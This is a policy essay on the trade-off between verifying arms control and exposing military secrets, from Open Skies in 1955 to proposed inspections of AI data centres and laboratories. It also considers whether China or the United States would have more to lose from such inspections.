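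### The two requirements

Without an agreement, the inspected state stays closed and builds weapons, and the inspector either tolerates this or starts a conflict. Both courses are wasteful. The two states could share the savings if the inspected state stopped arming and the inspector rewarded it with better offers, provided each could trust the other to keep the bargain.

In a closed deal the inspector relies on unilateral monitoring alone. In an open deal the inspected state also grants access. Either kind needs a good enough chance of detecting a violation, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. For an open deal, in slightly simplified notation, it is:

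δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

The right side is what the inspected state can expect to gain by cheating. N is its value from conflict once it has the new weapons, P is what it would receive if punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is what it risks. S is the largest reward the inspector could offer for good behaviour, and the inspected state loses it if the weapons appear (probability λ) or if the attempt fails but the inspector detects it (probability τ(1 − λ)). The same inequality applies to closed deals, with the lower detection chance of unilateral monitoring in place of τ.

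An open deal must also meet a security requirement:

1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W is the inspector's value from conflict while the other side is open, and C is what the inspected state would get without an agreement. The left side adds up what the two states could get by breaking the agreement. The inspector could attack in the next period, using what it has learned, and the inspected state could shut the inspectors out and start arming openly. The 1 is the value of the current period, which they have already divided. If these amounts total more than everything there is to share, no division can satisfy both states, and one will break the agreement.

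In the model, the two states could always reach an agreement if access gave the inspecting state no advantage in a conflict, however strong the temptation to cheat. If inspectors were certain to notice an attempt to arm, the inspecting state could respond exactly as it would have without an agreement. It would therefore lose nothing by signing, and both states would save the cost of arming.

This result depends on the assumption that enough access makes detection certain. Both governments conceded in 1955 that inspectors might miss a hidden stock of bombs, so a ban on nuclear weapons could have failed for that reason even if neither side had feared espionage.

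### An example with numbers

Let δ be 0.9, and let both λ and k be 0.1. The inspected state's value from conflict is 3, whether it is open or closed, and rises to 6 if it acquires the new weapons. The inspector's value is 5 while the other side is closed.

Without an agreement, the inspected state keeps trying to arm, at an expected total cost of 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, which leaves 9.47 to divide. The inspector offers the inspected state 3, just enough to avoid a conflict, and keeps 6.47. The inspector would get only 5 by fighting, so it tolerates the arming. An agreement would save the cost of arming, so S is about 0.53.

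The inspected state's expected gain from cheating is 0.9 × 0.1 × (6 − 3) − 0.1, or 0.17. Inspectors have to detect about 29 per cent of attempts to make the expected loss as large. They can miss most attempts because an attempt usually fails, and a state that is caught permanently loses the benefits of the agreement.

Suppose inspection detects 30 per cent of attempts and raises the value of conflict to the inspector from 5 to 5.4. The agreement holds. The inspector would still rather return to having no agreement, which is worth 6.47, than fight. The left side of the security requirement is 8.73, well below 10.

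If access instead raises the inspector's value from conflict to 6.9, the agreement fails both requirements. The left side of the security requirement is 10.08, slightly more than the total available to the two states. The reward for compliance also shrinks, because the inspector must receive at least 6.9 to keep the peace and the inspected state at least 3, which leaves only 0.1. The inspected state would expect to gain 0.17 by cheating and would risk 0.03.

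Between these two cases, an agreement is possible only if inspectors detect more:

| Inspector's value from conflict, with access | Detection needed for an agreement |
|---|---|
| 5 to 6.47 | 29% |
| 6.6 | 41% |
| 6.8 | 94% |
| More than 6.81 | No level is enough |

Inspectors would normally need more access to detect more, and that access could raise the inspector's value from conflict again. The required level of detection could then keep rising, and the two states might never reach it. The numbers in the table are arbitrary, but they illustrate how an agreement can tolerate some spying and then fail quite suddenly.

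### Refusing with nothing to hide

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state without an agreement stays closed even though both sides know that it is arming. They write in their online appendix that this decision "has nothing to do with concealing his arming". The state stays closed because opening up would make it do worse in a conflict, and the inspector would take advantage by making smaller offers or attacking. Governments, by contrast, often assume that a state which refuses inspection is hiding a violation.

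The proof also covers a state for which arming is not worth the cost. Such a state has no weapons programme to hide, but it gains nothing by allowing inspection and is worse off if the inspector can exploit what it sees. A state may therefore refuse inspection whether or not it is arming.

### Applying the model to Open Skies

Coe and Vaynman list the Soviet refusal of 1955 among their examples but do not work through it. Their model is hard to apply to this case, mainly because they designed it for agreements that limit arms, and Eisenhower's offer limited none. In the model, the savings from not arming make up for the risks of inspection, but Open Skies would have brought the risks without those savings.

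The two main Soviet complaints concern different parts of the same model. Khrushchev's complaint about intelligence concerned how much the flights would raise the American value from conflict (W), and Bulganin's complaint about disarmament concerned the missing reward (S). Eisenhower could have replied that the reward was a lower risk of surprise attack. Preparing such an attack could count as the forbidden act that inspectors were to detect, but aerial photographs would have given poor warning of an attack by bombers.

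Eisenhower also offered the Soviet Union equal rights to photograph the United States. Coe and Vaynman extend their model to two states that can both arm and inspect, and find that no deal is possible if the trade-off is too severe for either. Reciprocity helps little because a state that decides to attack can first close its own territory. An American government planning a war could have cancelled the Soviet flights and kept its photographs of Soviet airfields.

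The model has no separate variable for a state's weakness, which matters only if it makes exposure more useful to the rival. It often did for the Soviet Union, whose force was small. But if the Americans had already known every Soviet airfield, the flights would have harmed the Soviet Union much less, even though it would have been just as weak. A strong state can also face a severe trade-off if it keeps valuable secrets near the things inspectors need to see. In 1955 the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons design and excluded that subject from the exchange.

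The model also leaves out bluffing, since both sides know everything about each other except whether the inspected state is secretly trying to arm. It therefore cannot represent what Khrushchev later stood to lose if inspectors exposed his bluff about missiles.

### Britain's bare cupboard

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on the arms talks between the two world wars, when the great powers agreed to limit large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. The British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that inspection of ship numbers and gun sizes was "clearly unnecessary". The naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) had no inspectors, and they held down spending on large warships for over a decade, until political changes in Germany and Japan led both countries to abandon them.

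Soldiers and aircraft were harder to count. Factories that made airliners could switch to bombers, and conscription gave an army a large reserve outside its ranks. France insisted on inspection. Allied inspectors had already supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and even the French admitted that this had worked, so a lack of methods was not the obstacle.

Britain refused inspection because it did not want inspectors to see how low some of its stocks of war material were. In its 1932 paper, the Admiralty admitted that some were dangerously low and that this was acceptable only while other countries did not know. In 1933 the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister responsible for the navy, spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard".

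This is strong evidence that a major power can refuse inspection to hide its weakness, but it fits the model imperfectly. In the model, an adversary uses the information in a conflict, whereas the British feared losing an ally's confidence. Britain had guaranteed French security against a German attack in the Treaty of Locarno (1925), and ministers feared that inspectors would show France the guarantee was worthless. The model better fits the fear of American officials in the same period that Japan would learn too much from inspections about the defences of the Philippines.

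Coe and Vaynman also considered whether governments limited warships because they were offensive weapons. The negotiators discussed the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, but each country claimed that the weapons it relied on most were defensive, and they never agreed on a definition.

### Saddam Hussein's palaces

After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors went to Iraq to make sure it gave up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq obstructed many of their visits. It had suspended its programmes by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003, although it planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended.

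Coe and Vaynman, drawing on a study by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors to protect himself. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

Saddam's palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, so inspectors needed to search them, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, whose staff the inspectors wanted to interview, was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes and also for Saddam's bodyguards and personal safety. In captured recordings of his meetings, officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind.

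Senior American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of guilt. Some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might also be protecting his regime, but their view did not prevail. In 2002 the American intelligence agencies concluded, with almost no direct evidence, that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons. They reasoned that evidence would be scarce because Iraq was good at concealment.

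The mistake was understandable, because Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. American officials knew that the Iraqi government had cheated before, and its refusals looked the same after it stopped cheating. If Sergei Khrushchev was right about his father's reasons, Western leaders misread the refusal of Open Skies in a similar way.

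Coe and Vaynman go too far when they claim that without the trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse any inspection, and there would have been no war. Iraq's plan to resume its programmes gave it another reason to resist permanent inspection. In November 2002, under threat of invasion, it readmitted inspectors and let them into palaces, and the United States still invaded four months later. The evidence is much stronger on why Saddam obstructed inspections than on what would have happened if he hadn't.

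### Domestic politics, habit and empty offers

Other scholars accept that fear of espionage sometimes hindered arms control but think domestic politics did more to prevent it. Coe and Vaynman place Nancy Gallagher (*The Politics of Verification*, 1999) in this group. They reply that domestic quarrels over inspection are mostly about how much is enough, and that these quarrels matter only because access is dangerous. If access were harmless, governments could accept as much as the most suspicious senators or generals demanded.

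The reply works for sceptics who would support an agreement if the inspection were good enough. It does not deal with people who oppose any agreement, or who value the talks for other reasons. In January 1955, for example, the Pentagon hoped to use the talks to expose Moscow.

The best evidence in Coe and Vaynman's own material that domestic politics mattered is the Soviet change of mind about inspection under Mikhail Gorbachev. In August 1986 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed inspections of conventional forces. Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would discover how weak and disorganized the Soviet divisions in Europe were and "see all that shame". The political members outvoted him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that resistance to inspection had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and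 inadequacies".

Coe and Vaynman interpret this as a discovery that the trade-off was milder than the generals had claimed. But the divisions were presumably no better organized than before, so the politicians may instead have stopped caring whether the army was embarrassed. If the severity of the trade-off depends on who is judging it, outsiders will find it hard to measure in advance, and the theory will be hard to test. Besides the change in politics, the Americans had also designed narrower inspections for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, including a sensor at the exit of the missile plant that revealed less than a full search would.

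The Soviet Union accepted inspection under the Antarctic Treaty, which suggests that habit or ideology is a weaker explanation for its refusals elsewhere. At one stage of the mid-1960s talks on a missile freeze, it even proposed inspecting declared missiles and the factories that made them.

Some negotiations failed because American proposals were insincere. But officials could safely make such proposals only because they expected Moscow to find the inspections dangerous, so the trade-off between verifying an agreement and exposing military secrets partly explains the insincere offers too.

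A more basic objection is that the model assumes states will reach any agreement that leaves both better off, however they divide the gains. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that governments hold out for better terms, and that a government that seems eager for arms control may have to make concessions in other disputes. Governments also have to believe that going without an agreement is dangerous, and he writes that during the Cold War it took the Cuban missile crisis to convince them. He thinks both sides must be seriously open to a deal before the problem of inspection and espionage matters much. This condition was at least partly met in 1955, because both governments feared a surprise attack.

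In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) now gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty caused by political change, such as new leadership, can make arms control possible. States that had expected a rival to deceive them may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. This is a plausible account of 1987, when Gorbachev had been in power for less than three years. But the years after Stalin's death should have offered a similar opening, so a change of leaders was not enough.

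### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

How severe the trade-off is depends partly on the weapon. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, with a ban on turning it into weapons. Inspectors could check the production ban at a few large plants. They might have to visit many military bases to check the ban on weapons work, because that work is small in scale and easy to disguise as tests of ordinary explosives.

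Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, develop this idea with two variables. One is distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how a state develops and deploys it, and how quickly civilian versions can become weapons. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need more access to detect cheating.

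Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors checking one thing are likely to learn about many others. In the earlier model, an agreement needs more access when distinguishability is poor, and that access reveals more if integration is also high.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies. Some changed category over time, which gives 29 cases:

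| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian versions** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Few obstacles to agreement. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States rely on unilateral monitoring or restrict inspectors' access. |
| **Hard to tell from civilian versions** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Intrusive inspection may be acceptable. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and, after 1970, space technology. Agreement is very unlikely. |

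Nuclear technology shows that a state can accept close inspection if the inspection reveals little about anything else. The plants that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so inspectors have to look inside. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet members of the international inspection teams would steal industrial secrets from West Germany's civilian nuclear programme, but they did not mention any danger to the armed forces or the rest of the economy.

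Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of poor distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone". By the late 1970s, space technology had both features. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armed forces and companies were using satellites for many purposes. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban could not be verified, and that disclosing information about American space systems could create "an unacceptable risk". During the last attempt, the same two governments agreed to intrusive inspections of their intermediate-range missiles, so bad relations alone cannot explain the failure to limit anti-satellite weapons.

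The two studies give different reasons for the first agreement on strategic missiles in 1972, eight years after the freeze talks failed. Coe and Vaynman credit reconnaissance satellites, which could count launching silos but could not reliably count missiles. The negotiators therefore limited launchers and did without inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe emphasize that the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launching sites for its space programme and its missiles in the early 1960s, but later put the missiles in silos that looked nothing like space-launch pads. Both changes probably helped, since the satellites needed silos to count.

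In this scheme, bombers are easy to tell from civilian aircraft, but the technology behind them has many other uses. States can therefore limit bombers if they rely on unilateral monitoring or restrict where inspectors go. Eisenhower asked for flights over the whole country, while Moscow's later offers confined flights to zones. Some restriction seems reasonable under the scheme, but it can't show that the zones Moscow chose were large enough.

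The dead zone contains only five cases, and one of them, biotechnology, did produce an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count this case in favour of their theory because the convention has major verification problems. That is fair if they are predicting a failure to inspect, but the case fits less well if they are predicting that states won't reach an agreement at all.

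They also put artificial intelligence in the dead zone and expect attempts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". They think military AI systems will look like civilian ones, so inspectors would need access to their inner workings, which could reveal secrets about many other weapons and products. This prediction is about limits on the military uses of AI, and inspectors checking a limit on the amount of computing in a data centre would look for different evidence and come across different secrets.

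## What would inspectors of AI data centres and laboratories learn?

What inspectors would learn depends on what an agreement limits. Most proposals concentrate on computing, because companies train the most capable AI models in data centres full of specialized chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide in large numbers. Inspectors could count the chips without learning how any model works. But they could not learn from a count what the chips had been doing, and finding out would bring them much closer to the owner's secrets.

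### What an agreement might limit

One candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring those between 10²² and 10²⁴. This limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists other proposals that put the ban at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷.

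*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) considers a milder agreement. The United States and China could keep training large models, but they would declare every run above a threshold and let a joint body monitor it.

An agreement would also have to deal with undeclared clusters, which are groups of linked chips that the owner has not reported. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Finally, governments might limit how companies run finished models, for example by requiring tests for dangerous abilities before a wide release.

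*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' work into four questions. Did the declared computing happen as the owner described it? Did it follow the rules? Did the declared clusters also do something else? Does the state have clusters it hasn't declared? Owners would declare their large clusters and what they use them for. The declarations of use would include training data, code and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The paper treats these as much more sensitive than a list of clusters, and would rely on technology that lets inspectors test the information without reading it.

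Much of that technology is unfinished or untested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), also from MIRI, argues that governments could often make up for this by giving inspectors more access, such as letting them enter data centres, count chips and install cameras. Inspectors could start such visits now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes such visits as established but invasive. An agreement signed soon would therefore probably reveal more to inspectors than one signed after the technology had matured.

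### Checking a limit on training compute

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about the speed of an H100. The run lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. On average the chips achieve 40 per cent of their top speed, a figure known as their utilization. The total is:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If the agreement set a threshold of 10²⁶, the run would cross it on the 29th day. To check this, inspectors would need to know the number of chips, their utilization and the length of the run. With only the chip count and the dates, they could establish only that the total was at most 7.8 × 10²⁶. To show that the run had stayed within the limit, the owner would have to prove that utilization was below 13 per cent.

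A rival would like to know all three figures. It could estimate how large a model the company can train from the number of chips, and when the model will be ready from the dates. Utilization partly reflects engineering skill. Baker and colleagues say that 50 per cent is common in training, and a company that achieves it does a quarter more work than a competitor that gets 40 per cent out of the same chips.

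An owner who has obeyed the limit may have to disclose even more. Suppose the company declares a run of only 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its cluster had 216 million chip-hours available over the 90 days (a chip-hour is one chip working for an hour). At 40 per cent utilization, the declared run used 62.5 million of them, and the remaining 153.5 million were enough for another 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice the threshold. The inspectors would have to ask what else the cluster had been doing, which might have been serving customers, modelling drugs or working for an intelligence agency.

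This calculation is one of three methods that Baker and colleagues describe for "compute accounting", and its weak point is the assumed utilization. If the chips ran at 50 per cent while the inspectors assumed 40, the declared run would have taken only 50 million chip-hours, fewer than the inspectors calculated. The company could have used the excess for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of hidden computation. Inspectors can prevent this by assuming a high utilization, but then an honest company with less skilled engineers can't account for all its chip-hours.

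The other two methods rely on physical measurements, mainly of electricity. Inspectors would either estimate the number of operations from the power that the chips drew, or check that the pattern of power use over time matched the declared work. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), power readings leave some room for hidden computing even if inspectors also check the declared numerical precision. Inspectors could get a more reliable figure by rerunning the declared work on their own hardware, but they would need the company's code and, to reproduce part of a training run, its data and a saved copy of the weights.

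### What outsiders can already see

Rivals already know some of this without anyone's consent. In a search limited to large sites, the research institute Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to find those that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Epoch also identified which company owned 15.7 million of the chips, so outsiders know much more about who has them than about where they are. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

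Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. A single cluster of all these chips, run as in the earlier example, could do 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. But it would draw about 1,000 megawatts, and a satellite would have a good chance of spotting it.

Size matters because of cooling. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. The choice of threshold therefore determines how much a rival can check by unilateral monitoring. At 40 per cent utilization for 90 days, the figures are roughly these:

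| Training run | Chips needed | Power | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.3 megawatts | Unlikely |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 3 megawatts | Not reliably |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 32 megawatts | Probably, unless the owner hid it |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 320 megawatts | Very probably |

The table makes the search look easier than it would be. A cheating state could use a tenth of the chips for ten times as long, or spread a run over several small sites. The 10-megawatt limit also rests on a single test, in which software written by Joshua Clymer recognized every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, and they also have spies and intercepted messages.

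With a threshold of 10²⁶ or more, inspectors could mostly confine themselves to large sites that a rival has already seen from space. With a threshold of 10²⁴ they would be looking for a few hundred chips, and under the 16-chip limit for a couple of servers. Any office, warehouse or military base could house those. Scher and colleagues would look for them by tracking chips from the factory, using intelligence and whistleblowers, and inspecting suspicious places. But inspectors with a right to search almost anywhere would have access much like what Eisenhower asked for. (Aircraft would be less help than they were in 1955. They could photograph a building more closely than a satellite can, but they would still see only the outside, and a state can refuse to let them in.)

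### What else inspectors would come across

How much collateral information inspectors picked up would depend on how far the agreement let them go:

| What inspectors see | Does checking compliance require it? | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Site layout and power supply | Partly, to rule out hidden rooms and unmetered cables | Plan an air strike or sabotage |
| Number and type of chips | Yes | Estimate how large a model the state can train, and how soon |
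| Origin of the chips | Only if the agreement tracks chips from the factory | Find the suppliers and cut them off |
| Utilization and breakdowns | Utilization, yes; breakdowns when the chip-hours don't add up | Judge the owner's engineering and the reliability of its machines |
| Training code and data | Only if inspectors re-run or review the training | Copy the methods |
| Model weights | Only if inspectors re-run part of the training or test the model | Copy the model |
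| Other users of the cluster | Enough to show that they weren't training a large model | Learn which military or intelligence work depends on it |
| Users' questions and the model's answers | Only if the agreement limits how models are used | Read companies' and governments' private business |

By 2025 the United States was restricting exports of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries. Inspectors who compared serial numbers with factory records might discover which dealers had broken those controls. A state that had smuggled in some of its chips might refuse inspection to protect its suppliers, even if it had kept every promise about training. Its rival could easily take the refusal as a sign of cheating, as American officials did with Iraq.

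Daley points out that patterns of outages may reveal how reliable a nation's computers are. Detailed records can also show small effects. Baker and colleagues report that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model, it noticed that the speed of the work varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. They treat temperature as one of the influences on a chip's speed. A rival with such records might be able to tell how close a cluster was to the limits of its cooling.

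Military and intelligence users pose a harder problem. Daley notes that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Inspectors accounting for 153.5 million chip-hours would need to know only that an intelligence agency was not training a large model, not what it was computing. But even a bare record of the hours might show a sudden rise in the agency's computing, and a rival might guess the reason. The two states could protect the secret by agreeing to exempt military clusters, but each would then have a place to carry out a forbidden run.

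Checking limits on how companies run their models would involve the most people. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's link to the outside world instead of each chip or server, which would leave fewer machines to watch. But this link carries customers' questions and the model's answers, so what inspectors learned would depend on what the equipment recorded.

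### Counting hardware and reading ideas

Laboratory inspectors would be looking at ideas, whereas data centre inspectors mainly count machines and measure what they do. Governments might still want laboratories inspected, because a limit on computing does not stop researchers from finding ways to train a better model with the same chips.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that governments could use to enforce a ban on some kinds of AI research. Inspectors might review research plans before work begins, go through training code and data, interview researchers, or oversee monitoring software on the researchers' computers. Auditors might work full-time inside AI companies, as US regulators have done at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. They might also check what researchers ask AI models to do, since models are doing more and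 more of the research.

Counting chips would not be much help. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett of the new methods behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no way to find all clusters of that size. (Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers would still need bigger and more visible clusters to find out which were worth using.)

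Interviews would reach many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to its Gemini models. In a group that large, someone might well let slip that the company had broken the rules, but people could also give away methods that the inspectors didn't need to know. Baker and colleagues would therefore limit the questions to a narrow list that both sides had agreed on.

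Limiting inspectors to a list of questions can't control what they understand. Nobody can memorize a file of a trillion numbers, and guards can search visitors for storage devices, but a good engineer may need to hear only a sentence to grasp why a rival's training works better than his own. Scher acknowledges that such secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure, and warns that badly designed measures could leak sensitive information. Staffing is part of the difficulty, because an inspector with the expertise to recognize a forbidden advance in AI would also be able to use it.

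### Targets and copies

In 1955 locations and numbers were valuable mainly because the other side's planners could use them to choose bombing targets. A list of data centres could be used the same way. Baker and colleagues concede this, but reply that a similar risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear bases were.

The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the two countries exchanged that information decades after Geneva, when both had missiles that could survive an attack. Moscow had refused while its force was small. A better reason to think a list would do little harm is that the largest data centres are already visible from space, whereas in 1955 the Americans did not know where many Soviet bases were.

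AI inspection could also let a rival copy what it inspects. Photographing a Bison bomber did not give the United States the bomber, but anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a phone. The thief would still need chips to run the model, and a great many to run it for millions of users. But he would avoid the cost and delay of training it, and the owner might not notice the theft.

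The closest 1950s parallel to model weights and code is nuclear weapons design, which Eisenhower left out of his exchange of blueprints. A government today could similarly open its data centres to inspectors but keep its weights and code out of the agreement. Its rival would then have to accept a less precise estimate of total training compute, and would learn little about what the resulting models could do.

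### Combining harmless data

An agreement that kept inspectors away from code and weights could still reveal more than its drafters intended. Daley worries about routine reports on a laboratory's computing that look harmless one at a time but together might show the timing of its experiments. A rival could compare the reports with power use, satellite images, hiring and publications, and work out when the next model was due or how quickly the country could mobilize its computers.

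Suppose a company reports only the chip-hours it spends on training each month. The figure falls sharply in March, and the company releases a new model in June. It falls again in October, and another model follows in January. The next time the figure falls, a rival can expect a new model in about three months, even though no single report contained that information.

The rival can also keep the reports and analyse them again later with better AI. Daley argues that a state deciding whether to accept inspection must consider what others may later infer from the stored data, as well as what they can infer now. He gives no example of anyone doing this with records of computing, so the fear is reasonable but so far untested. It matters more for secrets that stay useful for longer. A training schedule or a clever method may be out of date within a couple of years, possibly before anyone has the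 tools to extract it from old reports. The position of an electricity substation, or an intelligence agency's dependence on one data centre, could stay useful for much longer.

Combined data can also mislead analysts, as the photograph of Bison bombers near Leningrad misled the Americans. An analyst who sees activity in a computing cluster drop might conclude that a powerful new model has finished training, even though the real cause is a cooling failure.

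## Would the state behind in AI fear inspection more than the state ahead?

China is behind the United States in AI, and its government would probably have more to fear than the American government from inspectors who counted chips in data centres. The American government would have more to fear from inspectors in laboratories, where a Chinese visitor might learn how to copy the models that give the United States its lead. This is mostly inference, because neither government has publicly asked the other to open a data centre or a laboratory. The best evidence comes from related disputes over chips, published models and spies.

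### How far behind is China?

The gap between the best American and Chinese models is fairly narrow. The institute Epoch AI compares models by combining their scores on many tests. It found that between 2023 and the end of 2025 the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by four to fourteen months, with an average of about seven. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues similarly estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

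Both estimates are about a year old, and Epoch could compare only models that companies had released. A laboratory that keeps its best model to itself for several months is further ahead than the tests show.

More recent statements about the American lead are vaguer. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in autumn 2026 that the United States was ahead but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. President Trump claimed a larger lead in November but gave no figures, saying "We're leading in AI by a lot", as reported by Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*, an article for The Epoch Times.

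China seems to be much further behind in making chips. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 20 November that the Chinese were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending American export controls and offered no measurement. He also said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they may buy with an American licence. That could mean they have enough chips of their own, or that Beijing has pressed them to buy Chinese ones.

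The gap in total computing is easier to quantify. In the count Koopmanschap and Barten use, China has about one in eighteen of the world's leading AI chips. If China also had all the chips of smaller companies and unknown owners, which is very unlikely, its share would be 22 per cent. The count doesn't measure how much computing Chinese companies rent abroad.

A country with far fewer chips can still be only months behind in models, because a large training run needs only some of its chips. A Chinese company that gathered 112,000 chips, a tenth of the national total, could do about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilization. The shortage would instead limit how many experiments it could try and how many customers it could serve.

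### What China could lose

A chip count would show American officials whether their export controls were working. If inspectors found a severe shortage, Washington would have good reason to keep the controls and look for gaps in them. Chinese negotiators would also find it harder to act as if they did not need American chips. Acting that way is the closest parallel to Khrushchev's bluff about missiles, but China's shortage is already well known. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

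The origin of the chips would be more sensitive than their number. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had smuggled, or tried to smuggle, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Serial numbers could lead American investigators to other networks. A Chinese company that rents computing power overseas might also lose access to a data centre if it told inspectors it had trained a model there, because the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips in such centres on 16 November 2026.

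Military users would be a problem for both countries, but revealing them could hurt a Chinese company more. The United States restricts exports to Chinese firms that it links to the armed forces, so a cloud company that inspectors found working for the People's Liberation Army could lose its foreign suppliers. An American company with Pentagon contracts, which are often public, depends much less on Chinese export approval.

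Inspectors could also find out how far Chinese chips depend on foreign parts. In 2025 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found components from Taiwan and South Korea in samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C, then one of the best Chinese AI chips. Inspectors could also learn how many of these chips were in use and whether newer ones still needed the foreign parts. Washington would then know which supplier to press next.

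Finally, a detailed plan of a data centre would help someone who wanted to sabotage or bomb it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues makes this worse, because its means of enforcement include disrupting dangerous AI projects. Chinese officials have a recent example in Iran. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites there that international inspectors had been visiting for years, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. Nobody has shown that the inspectors' reports helped the attackers, who had their own intelligence.

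China is much safer from such an attack than Iran was. By outside estimates it had about 600 nuclear warheads in 2025, and some of its missiles can reach the United States. The comparison with 1955 is weakest here, because the Soviet Union was hiding the weapons it relied on to deter an attack, whereas China does not rely on its data centres for deterrence. Even if the American government knew the location of every chip in China, it would still have to take the missiles into account before attacking. Covert sabotage is a more realistic danger than an open attack.

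An agreement might also offer China something in return. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that only states that accept an international agency's safeguards should be able to import the most advanced chips. Access to these chips would be most valuable to a country short of them. But China would depend on a supplier that has cut it off before, and it is trying to build a complete chip industry of its own.

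### What the United States could lose

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI and might leak sensitive information. The lead would be lost whoever checks compliance, because a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would stop American companies from using most of their extra chips to train larger models. Any leak would come from the checking itself, and the leading state would have more to lose from it.

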